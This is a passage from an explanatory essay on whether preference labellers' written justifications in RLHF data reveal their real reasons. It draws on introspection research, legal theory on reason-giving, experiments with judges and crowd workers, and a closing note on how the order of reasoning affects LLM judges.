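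Experience offers some protection. Strohmaier and de Jong cite a study in which specialist bankruptcy judges ignored a debtor's race and apologies, both of which influence ordinary people, but other studies they review found judges about as biased as anyone else. Most of the experiments on motivated reasoning in law, including Sood's, used members of the public, who are closer to crowd workers than judges are.

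### Labels with no settled preference behind them

In the cases so far, the labeller had a real preference but misreported its cause. Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were barely related. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels are also given without a real opinion, especially on questions of value.

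They searched two public datasets with ratings out of 100 for cases in which one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such comparisons differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 did. One PRISM participant saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a routine greeting on three occasions, and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave the maximum harm rating to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

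Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the participants also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ratings can't just be random errors that cancel out.

The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models, and that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Both datasets also use numerical ratings, which can drift more than a choice between two answers.

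The findings still suggest a troubling problem with justifications. If a project had asked the PRISM participant to explain each rating of the greeting, the participant would probably have given three sensible explanations: that it was too generic, that it was perfectly adequate, and that it was friendly and prompt. None could have reflected a settled view, because the participant didn't have one. A form with no option for a tie, like NVIDIA's, invites the same kind of explanation whenever two answers are equally good.

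A labeller's condition could also affect the label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged strain may come to reward different answers. They adapt the formula that underlies most reward models so that the value r of an answer y to a prompt x also depends on the labeller's state s. The probability of preferring y to a rival y′ is then

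P(y preferred, in state s) = σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) )

and the reward model learns the average over all the states in which people worked. Suppose a rested labeller values a careful answer one point above a breezy one, and so prefers it 73% of the time. An exhausted labeller values it half a point lower than the breezy one and prefers it 38% of the time. If exhausted people produce a third of the labels, the careful answer wins 61% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring the figure back to 73%.

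Those numbers are only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but have not measured an effect. They note that preference datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what a labeller had read beforehand. Written justifications are unlikely to supply this information. Few people would tell an employer that they preferred an answer because they were tired, and HelpSteer3's ban on the first person would have made it awkward to say so.

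### When people are right about their reasons

A reason written after a judgment can still be the real one, though sceptics often infer too quickly that it is false. The name Tips may catch a labeller's eye and make them prefer B at once, even if they only work out a minute later that this was why. Similarly, Hutcheson's hunches followed long study of the case, and his written opinion might well name the facts that had produced them.

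Several of the experiments also hid the true cause of the choice. The stockings were identical, so no shopper could have given a good reason for choosing one, and in the choice-blindness studies the researchers removed what the person had chosen. These designs show that people can produce convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the choice, and that readers can't tell them from real ones. They don't measure how often people do this when the two options differ and neither is removed. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that inventing reasons is the norm, but call this a "radical reading" of their results.

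Nisbett and Wilson qualified their findings more carefully than many who cite them. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that the cause they planted was often not the main one. If memorising "ocean" and "moon" raised the share of students who said Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" could be the correct explanation for them.

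Critics have disputed the article ever since. One of the latest replies, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper who compared the stockings and judged the last pair to be the finest knit may be reporting the decision accurately, without knowing why that pair seemed finer. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it helps an auditor little. If reading order made answer B seem clearer, "B is clearer" is an honest report, but the auditor can't learn from it that order affected the judgement.

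The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, who ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main ones, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and the researchers inferred the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and real weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average for homes.

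Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett's comparison with strangers, but made it harder for participants to outperform them. They showed the strangers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So they knew something about their own choices that an attentive observer could not work out, an advantage Nisbett and Wilson had failed to find.

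The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were listed on the screen, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson mostly tested influences that nobody would think to list. People may know fairly well how they weighed the things they were considering, but know nothing about what else affected them. A labeller could then report reliably on whether the character limit mattered more than the hashtags, but not on whether B won because they read it last.

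Justifying a label accurately is also harder than giving the reports in these studies. Morris and colleagues' participants described a general policy after 100 choices, whereas a labeller has to explain a single choice, and someone who usually puts accuracy first may have relied on layout that time. Chatbot answers aren't presented as a list of nine attributes, either. A project could still use the method by asking labellers, after a long batch, how much length, accuracy and tone had counted. It could then compare their replies with their labels and with the guesses of paid observers. If the observers did just as well, the labellers' accounts would add nothing to what could already be inferred from the labels.

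## The case for treating a reason as a claim to be tested

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom imagined a scientist who announces a vaccine against cancer and explains that they wrote 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, put the slips in a hat and drew one. This is a ridiculous way to choose a vaccine, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works, which others can test. Wasserstrom thought much the same about court rulings. Whether good legal reasons support one side is a separate question from what led the judge to favour it.

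This distinction suggests a third view of written justifications, which treats a reason as a claim to be tested. An auditor can accept that a labeller picked advertisement B for its neat layout and still use R1, the written reason about the missing product name, because the auditor can check it against the two texts in the file.

### Reaching a decision and justifying it

Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a ruling, which he called discovery, from whether the law supports it, which he called justification. In *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, Silveira (2014) recounts Wasserstrom's argument that the legal realists had been studying discovery and their opponents, the formalists, had been studying justification, so both could be right. Hutcheson's hunch is part of discovery, and the written opinion is part of justification. Wasserstrom still thought judges should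 test a hunch before acting on it.

Frederick Schauer, another American legal scholar, accepts much of the realists' account. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), he argues that people exaggerate the importance of candour in judges' opinions, as long as judges don't write them as accurate reports of their thinking.

The comparison with the vaccine makes preference labels seem easier to test than they are, though. No trial can show that B is the better advertisement in the way a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works. The auditor has only the texts, the project's guidelines and their own judgment.

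Legal theorists have also questioned how separate the two matters are. Bruce Anderson, whose work Silveira discusses, argues that judges keep having new ideas about a case while they test their first one. Silveira also cites Ronald Dworkin, who held that in very hard cases we should evaluate whether the judge decided responsibly. Dworkin's point matters for preference labels when the reasons for each answer are about equally strong. An auditor could then defend either label on paper, and would learn more from knowing whether the labeller had weighed those reasons at all.

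### A reason reaches beyond its case

Schauer's 1995 article "Giving Reasons" makes the third view more demanding. Schauer argues there, and again in the later book, that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, although other considerations may outweigh it. People who give a reason therefore commit themselves, at least provisionally, to a rule. Schauer compares this to making a promise, because others may rely on it.

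Giving a reason commits a person to applying it in similar cases, though there can be exceptions. Someone who says they give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children should expect a friend to ask them to donate to another charity that does the same. They can point to a difference between the charities or say they have run out of money, but they owe the friend an answer.

Courts don't always honour such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce property agreements that excluded buyers by race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a property owner who uses trespass law to keep people out because of their race. The Court was unwilling to take it that far, and Schauer cites the case as an example of a court not taking its reason very seriously.

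A labeller who writes that hashtags are inappropriate in advertisements (R2) has similarly made a claim about all advertisements on the basis of one pair. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, endorses Schauer's warning that judges who make a rule while looking at a single dispute tend to treat it as typical, so the rule gives a good result in that case but may work badly in others. Sherwin thinks that reading earlier decisions partly corrects the problem, because it brings other situations to mind. She would also treat a new rule as tentative until it had proved sound in a good number of cases. R2 deserves the same caution until someone has tested it on other requests, including some for social media posts.

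Labellers can also commit themselves to less by giving narrower reasons, as Schauer notes a court may do when it is wary of binding itself. "The hashtags push three of A's slogans over the limit" is narrower than R2 and easier to check.

### Review on the stated grounds

American courts hold government agencies to the reasons they gave. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the managers of a utility company who had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the plan. The SEC conceded that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but it made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already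 established for people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The SEC then defended its order on a different ground, that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such abuses. But it refused to uphold the order on a ground the SEC had not relied on when issuing it, and the case went back to the agency.

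Appeal judges treat lower courts more forgivingly than agencies. They uphold a correct result reached for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would be wasteful if the lower court would only reach the same result again. The judges have the power to supply the right legal reason themselves. In *Chenery*, though, Congress had given the policy judgment to the SEC, so the judges could not make it on the agency's behalf. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that courts also regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated.

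Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was only making the SEC use more words, and he had a point. When the case returned four years later, Justice Murphy wrote in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* that the agency had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court ruled in the SEC's favour.

An auditor who rejects a labeller's reason can keep the label because they see a better reason for it, as an appeal court would, or send the pair back to the labeller. The right choice depends on whose judgment the label is supposed to record.

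Courts seldom ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one, but the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the evidence before the Secretary could reasonably support this choice. It also repeated that judges may not reject a stated reason simply because the official had other, unstated ones. By that standard, a labeller's unstated preference for neat layouts would not alone be grounds for rejecting R1.

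The Court nevertheless sent the decision back, because the only reason the Secretary had given appeared contrived. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents had come to light. The Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that voting rights had played any part at that point. The department's policy director didn't know why the Secretary wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get two other government offices to request the data. The Justice Department showed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped draft its letter.

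Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared endless disputes about motive. The majority replied that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring agencies to give reasons.

The case is awkward for the third view because the Secretary's reason had passed the Court's other checks, and the judges needed the internal documents to see what was wrong with it. A project could log when a labeller clicked and what they typed and deleted afterwards, but a finished justification doesn't include that record.

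### Three tests on two advertisements

An auditor who takes the third view could put three questions to each stated reason:

1. Is it true of the two texts?
2. Does it support the label under the project's guidelines?
3. Does the labeller apply it to the next pair?

For the advertisements, the observations behind R1 (the missing name), R2 (the hashtags) and R4 (B's missing theme) are plainly true. Whether R3 is true depends on what the user meant by "count limit 100".

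| Meaning of "count limit 100" | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters per advertisement, with hashtags | Over the limit in three of four (119, 105, 90 and 120) | Within the limit |
| 100 characters per advertisement, without hashtags | Within the limit (95, 77, 70 and 95) | Within the limit |
| 100 characters for all the advertisements together | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| 100 words for all the advertisements together | Within the limit (65 words) | Within the limit |

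If R3 limits characters, A breaks it and B keeps to it. Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team list R3 as a limit on characters, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it a "word-count constraint", which A would satisfy.

On the second test, NVIDIA's priorities of helpfulness and correctness don't determine whether hashtags make an advertisement better or worse, so R2 supports the label only if the auditor shares the labeller's view of advertising. R1 seems safer if Tips is the name of a product, since an advertisement that doesn't name the product is of little use to the seller. But the user asked for "ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", and may have wanted advertisements that pass on a tip, to play in advance. In that case, only A fits the request.

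R4 is true and relevant, but it favours A. Someone who prefers B therefore has to explain why B's missing theme matters less than A's missing name, and none of the four pooled reasons does this. A labeller could write that A's failure to name the product outweighs B's failure to mention playing in advance, because readers can't buy something whose name they don't know. An auditor could dispute that ranking, or check whether the labeller's other choices follow it.

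Suppose instead that the auditor rejects R2 and R3 and thinks R1 and R4 cancel out. They might still keep a weak preference for B because it is shorter, which is NVIDIA's tie-breaker. The label would then be upheld on a ground nobody had stated. An appeal court reviewing a lower court could uphold a decision that way, but the Supreme Court in *Chenery* would have sent the decision back.

The third test, which follows from Schauer's argument, needs more than one record. If the author of R2 next prefers an advertisement full of hashtags to an equally good one without any, they should explain why. They may have a good reason, such as that the second user asked for an Instagram post, so a single exception proves little. It would be stronger evidence if a labeller criticised hashtags in ten losing answers but did not mention them in ten winning ones. To find such a pattern, an auditor needs to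 know which labels came from the same person, and that person must have judged enough similar pairs.

All three tests tell an auditor where to look. How often real reviewers catch errors this way is an empirical matter.

### Whose standard the reason has to meet

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a language model on people's preference labels. The paper is about labels, not written justifications, but a labeller's role also affects what counts as a good reason and who may reject it.

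Under what Coyne calls the extension model, labellers stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every pair. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a rough cut-off in choosing labellers. Designers in this position can settle R3 and R2 by announcing whether hashtags count towards a limit and whether they want hashtags in advertisements. They can also overrule any label they disagree with. A bad reason for a good label does little harm, because the designers can supply a better reason.

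Under the evidence model, labellers tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what a community finds offensive. R2 would then be a claim about how advertising works or how readers react to hashtags. A labeller with marketing experience would deserve more weight than one without, and a survey of readers could prove either wrong.

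How the labeller reached the choice matters again here, despite Wasserstrom's distinction. A label chosen at random isn't evidence of anything, even if a good reason accompanies it. An auditor who finds that reason convincing is relying on their own reading of the two advertisements, not on the label.

The authority model treats labellers as a small legislature. Their judgment counts because they represent the public, if the developer chose them at random or as a representative sample. Coyne recommends this model for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. On such questions an auditor has less room to reject a labeller's reasons. Schauer points out that the theories behind jury verdicts and the secret ballot normally rule out asking why people decided as they did. An auditor could still tell labellers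 that they had misread an answer and ask them to decide again, much as the Supreme Court did with the SEC.

Coyne thinks that a single project will usually need more than one of these models, because questions of style, fact and politics need different standards. Vague instructions make it hard to tell which standard applies. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a labeller couldn't tell whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own view. R2 has the same problem. Its author may have been guessing what NVIDIA wanted, reporting how advertisers work or expressing a personal dislike. An auditor would have to check each of these differently, but can't tell from the sentence about hashtags which it was.

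Outsiders also need to know which model a developer is really using. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its labels as the independent judgment of experts or the public while keeping much of the control, and so appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

### True reasons for a biased choice

A biased labeller can pass the first two tests. Suppose someone tends to prefer whichever answer has headings and labelled options. B has them, so they choose B and write that A never mentions Tips. If A had had the headings instead, they could have chosen A and written that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both reasons are true and bear on the request.

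Courts have so many maxims for interpreting statutes that either side can nearly always find one to support its position, as the legal realist Karl Llewellyn mockingly observed. The Commerce Department's policy director was also looking for a respectable reason for a decision someone else had already made.

The third test makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If a labeller complains about a missing product name in one pair and overlooks the same omission in the next, an auditor can find the contradiction. But a labeller with a dozen acceptable reasons to choose from will seldom have to contradict themselves. They can also give the same reason different weight each time and explain this by differences between the requests.

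A project could limit this freedom by requiring labellers to state the best point for the losing answer and explain why it lost. R4 would then appear in every justification for B, and an auditor could see how often a missing theme counted for less than a missing name. A careful but biased labeller could still meet this requirement, because there are usually sensible reasons for either ranking in a close case.

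Such a bias also does the most damage in close cases. If labellers prefer the answer with headings in most of them, a reward model trained on the labels will learn to score headings highly, even if no labeller mentioned headings and every stated reason was true. To detect the bias, the project would have to show labellers the same text with and without headings and compare their choices, which it could do without collecting reasons.

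## Does having to write reasons change the decision?

Lawyers who say that writing improves judging have mostly relied on judges' own recollections. In 2016, the legal scholar John Zhuang Liu tested the idea in experiments with serving judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang during their training courses. These experiments and a large study of crowd workers are the best guide to whether requiring labelers to write reasons would change their preference labels.

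### A bribe that should not matter

In one experiment from the dissertation, Liu gave 145 judges a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges decided whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter. About half also read that she was a government official and that the stolen cash was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence, so if it led to longer sentences, the judges were prejudiced against her.

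Liu also varied the procedure. Some judges decided directly, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could open the decision page.

| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe | Gap | Average time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
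| Waited first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

Writing reasons first reduced the gap by about three-quarters, but so did waiting. Liu infers that writing probably works by making judges think for longer. If so, a labelling project could get the same benefit from a timer, without collecting any text. A timer might work less well on labellers, though. The judges sat in a classroom with little else to do, whereas a labeller paid per item at home can spend the minute on their phone.

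The results are also less certain than the table suggests. Only 51 judges decided directly and 41 waited. The statistical evidence for the 1.30-year gap is strong, but the evidence that writing or waiting reduced it is weak. The reduction from writing was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the reduction from waiting narrowly missed even that.

The results for verdicts differ from those for sentence length, and a verdict is more like a choice between two answers. Mentioning the bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and by 14 points among those who waited. Among those who wrote reasons, the rate was 3 points lower when the bribe was mentioned. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they give no sign that waiting made verdicts fairer.

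Liu also tested whether writing made the judges less responsive to everything in the file. The same judges read a theft case, and some were told that the defendant had recently served time for another theft, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The earlier conviction added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided directly, 1.01 when they wrote reasons first and 0.85 when they waited. So judges who wrote reasons still took account of a fact they were legally required to consider.

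The published article, Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), reports that both writing and waiting reduced the bias. It adds an experiment on judges who delegate the writing, as many do to their law clerks. Delegating made the bias stronger, possibly because people follow their first reaction more freely when somebody else has to find the arguments for it.

### Reasons before the verdict or after it

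Another of Liu's experiments tested whether it matters if judges write their reasons before or after giving a verdict. The judges decided a case in which a poor man, rushing his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle, hit someone who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay full compensation, which he could not easily afford. All 81 judges had to give both a verdict and written reasons, on separate pages. Of those who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered full compensation, against 32% of those who gave the verdict first. The reasons-first group also awarded more on average, about 183,000 yuan against 138,000.

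Judges who gave the verdict first were more confident in it than those who wrote their reasons first (69% against 56%). Liu suspects that writing the defence made them more convinced. Every judge wrote reasons, so the experiment can't show whether writing them afterwards is better or worse than not writing them at all.

Timing may also explain why experiments on judges' reasons seem to conflict. Liu and Li found that judges used ordinary legal arguments to justify biased rulings. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, contrasts this with the benefit Liu found when reasons came before the decision. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's experiment, which Liu describes, fits this pattern. Their judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, and the reasons they wrote after reaching a verdict never mentioned the defendant's character.

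HelpSteer3's labellers had to open each justification with the verdict, so their task looks more like the weaker procedure, though not exactly, because they had already rated each answer separately and could work out their reasons before typing. A project that wants reasons to influence the choice could put the text box before the preference scale and unlock the scale only once the labeller has written something. This takes almost no extra work, and at least one experiment on real judges supports it.

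The reasons may not have to be about the case. Liu gave other judges a dispute over a will in which a man had left his estate to his mistress instead of the wife who had nursed him. Before deciding, some had to explain a difficult, unrelated concept from German property law. Of these, 68% respected the will, compared with 46% of the rest, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Liu thinks explaining the concept put them in a legal frame of mind. Psychologists have often failed to replicate effects of this kind, so the result is weak evidence. If this explanation is right, though, any demanding task that reminds people which standards to apply may provide some of the benefit of writing reasons.

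### Following the rules more closely

Liu counts full compensation as the better decision because the law required it. Someone who thinks the law was too harsh on the motorcyclist could say that writing reasons made the judges' decisions worse.

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* reports four experiments on cases where the legal rule and fairness favour different outcomes. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. According to *Judicial Decision Making*, Katz's summary of this research, judges who wrote justifications decided more formalistically, keeping closer to the legal rule and giving less weight to fairness. Writing therefore affected how they balanced two legitimate considerations, as well as how careful they were.

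Labellers who write justifications may similarly rely more on their instructions, which supply ready-made reasons. A HelpSteer3 labeller who would have chosen A for its livelier slogans if there were no text box could instead choose B for staying under the 100-character limit, and cite correctness. This is an improvement if labellers are standing in for the developer, but it makes the label less informative if the developer wants to know which advertisement people like.

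Quick thinking can also favour rules over sympathy. Engel cites an experiment in which law students under time pressure were more likely to apply the law straightforwardly, though less confident that they were right. Applying the rule may have been their quickest option. A hurried labeller might likewise count characters because counting is easier than judging tone, and extra time could lead them to give the rule less weight.

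### Arguing both sides

Writing only in favour of one's choice may reinforce it. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, instead tried asking for reasons on both sides before the decision. They mailed a short case to professional judges in Sweden and to lay judges, who are members of the public sitting alongside the professionals. The case was an assault trial in which one witness had recently been in prison for illegal weapons possession and arms trafficking. The judges had to say how far this conviction counted against the witness's credibility.

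| Group | Not at all | Somewhat | Clearly or strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 professionals, no reasons | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| 96 professionals, reasons for and against | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 201 lay judges, no reasons | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 171 lay judges, reasons for and against | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Among the professionals, the effect depends on the seven people in the first group who gave the conviction clear or strong weight. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons led professionals to give the conviction less weight, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so if anything, giving reasons made them slightly harsher.

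Even the small effect among professionals may not be real. Zenker and colleagues assigned judges to the two versions at random, but far fewer completed the longer one, and the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't given reasons. The few judges who would have answered harshly may have been among those who didn't return it. The case also left little for written reasons to correct, since most judges in every group gave the conviction no weight.

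The Swedish results give little reason to expect that making labellers state the best point for the losing answer would improve the label, particularly if the labellers are more like lay judges than professional ones.

### Whether anyone will read the reasons

Liu tested whether the prospect of a reader, which might matter more than writing itself, changes judges' decisions, and found little difference. The case concerned a man who drowned while saving a boy, and whose insurance did not cover dangers he had brought on himself. Of the 25 judges who were told that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons anonymously, 64% awarded the family full compensation, compared with 62% of the 29 who were not told. Liu had expected the audience to make judges stick more closely to the contract.

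With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The judges also had little to fear from their audience, because nobody could trace a bad decision to an individual judge and the students couldn't overturn it. Engel describes an experiment by Eberhard Feess and Roee Sarel in which the possibility of an appeal did make decisions more accurate. An appeal court can reverse the ruling, which somewhat hurts the judge's pride and reputation.

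The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999 and found that it makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people decide than with what they decide. People should not know the audience's opinion, because they tend to move towards it if they do. If they learn about the audience only after they have committed themselves, they tend to defend what they have already chosen.

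The people running a labelling project can meet most of these conditions. They can tell labellers at the start that a reviewer will sample their justifications, choose a reviewer who knows the subject, and assess whether labellers compared the answers properly. Hiding the audience's opinion is harder, because labellers often work from detailed guidelines and receive corrections, so they soon learn what their supervisors like. If a supervisor once rejected an advertisement because of its hashtags, labellers may start to mention hashtags in their justifications and then to reject answers that contain them. The labels would become more consistent but less informative.

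### Crowd workers who had to copy out evidence

The strongest evidence that requiring written justifications improves labels comes from people rating web pages. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, whether pages were relevant to a search query. In one version, workers only gave a rating, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared the ratings with gold labels from TREC, a US government programme for evaluating search engines.

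| Measure | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These accuracy figures treat each page as either relevant or irrelevant. On a finer scale that separated relevant pages from highly relevant ones, the accuracy of single workers rose from 47% to 64%, and that of groups of five from 75% to 84%. McDonnell and colleagues calculated these gains without using the excerpts. They also found ways to use the excerpts, by giving them to a second worker or comparing them with one another. Since three workers who supplied excerpts were about as accurate as five who didn't, asking for excerpts could save money.

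The agreement and accuracy figures are not quite consistent. If only 65% of single ratings are right but the majority is right on 86% of pages, workers must have split three to two on many pages. Kappa then can't exceed about 0.37, but the reported value is 0.61. With excerpts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.64, below the reported 0.79. McDonnell and colleagues may have calculated the measures on different data or in different ways. Every measure is still better with excerpts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

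McDonnell and colleagues think that requiring excerpts discourages cheating, because finding a believable excerpt for a random rating takes about as much work as rating the page properly. They also suggest that experienced workers already look for supporting passages, so copying one adds little time. In the later journal version, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues also conclude that the extra time is minimal once workers have practice. But the two-second difference applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. These workers made up 8% of the workforce but produced about half of the ratings. In an older project that McDonnell and colleagues cite, trusted annotators typically took twice as long when they had to mark the words that supported their labels.

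### Why preference labels may not improve as much

Because the web-page study had gold labels, McDonnell and colleagues could tell that workers were agreeing on better answers. Most preference pairs have no comparable labels. If written justifications raised the kappa for a set of advertisements, we couldn't tell from the kappa alone whether labellers were judging the advertisements better or all turning to hashtags and character counts because these are easy to write about.

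An excerpt is also harder to fake than a sentence of praise. A worker has to open a page to find and copy two or three sentences showing that it is about dog adoption, and a program can check that the words appear there. A project collecting preferences could ask for excerpts from the two answers, which would work well for some kinds of justification. But a sentence copied from B shows only that B contains it, so it does little to explain why B is better than A.

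The ratings may also have improved because different people did the work. McDonnell and colleagues paid five cents for either version, but new workers took longer when they had to supply an excerpt, so anyone hoping to click through quickly had good reason to leave that version for easier work. If many did, some of the improvement came from losing careless workers rather than making the others more careful. That would still help a developer whose labellers are free to leave, but a company that adds a text box for a fixed team of employees would not get this part of the gain.

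HelpSteer can't show whether writing reasons changes the decision, because it has no comparison group, but an experiment that could would not be hard to design. A project could randomly assign labellers to write nothing, write before choosing, write after choosing, or just wait. Some pairs should include an answer with a planted factual error, which provides a gold label, and others should appear in both orders, which reveals position bias. The researchers would also need to record which labellers quit.

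### Choices that get worse with explanation

In matters of taste, having to explain a choice may make the choice worse. The best-known evidence comes from Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's 1991 article "Thinking Too Much". They had students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked from best to nearly worst. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking. For students who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, the correlation was 0.11.

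Wilson and Schooler propose that people can't easily say why they like a jam, so they think of plausible reasons that are easy to put into words, such as that it is chunky, and then adjust their opinion to fit. These reasons change the choice, whereas a justification invented after the fact does not. If a labeller who liked A's rhythm ended up preferring B because hashtags are easier to write about, the justification would be faithful, but the label would not record the labeller's first and perhaps better judgement.

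Students may not share the experts' taste in jam. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1993 study by using the students' own later opinion as the standard. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. This standard is closer to what a developer wants to know about its users.

Liu mentions both studies, and another in which deliberation impaired aesthetic judgements, but considers them largely irrelevant to courts because judging is typically analytical. Preference labelling includes both analytical and aesthetic tasks, so writing reasons is more likely to help labellers judge computer programs than jokes.

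A single pair can also involve both fact and taste. In the advertisements for Tips, whether A names the product is a matter of fact, but the appeal of its slogans is a matter of taste. A project could ask labellers to record their overall preference immediately, then write about the facts, then choose again. If the two choices differ, the record would show that writing changed the label, though someone would still have to decide which choice to use.

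### Asking AI judges for reasons

An AI judge's written reasons can affect its verdict only if it writes them first, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the request for reasons could still influence it, since that request is in the prompt, but the model reaches the verdict before it has written out any argument.

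Working through a problem before grading can help a great deal when there is something to work out. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple example, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 attempts to grade answers to maths problems. It failed in only six when the prompt told it to solve each problem itself first, and in three when it was given a solution it had produced separately. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and current ones would find these problems easy, but the experiment shows how easily a convincing wrong answer can mislead a judge that hasn't solved the problem.

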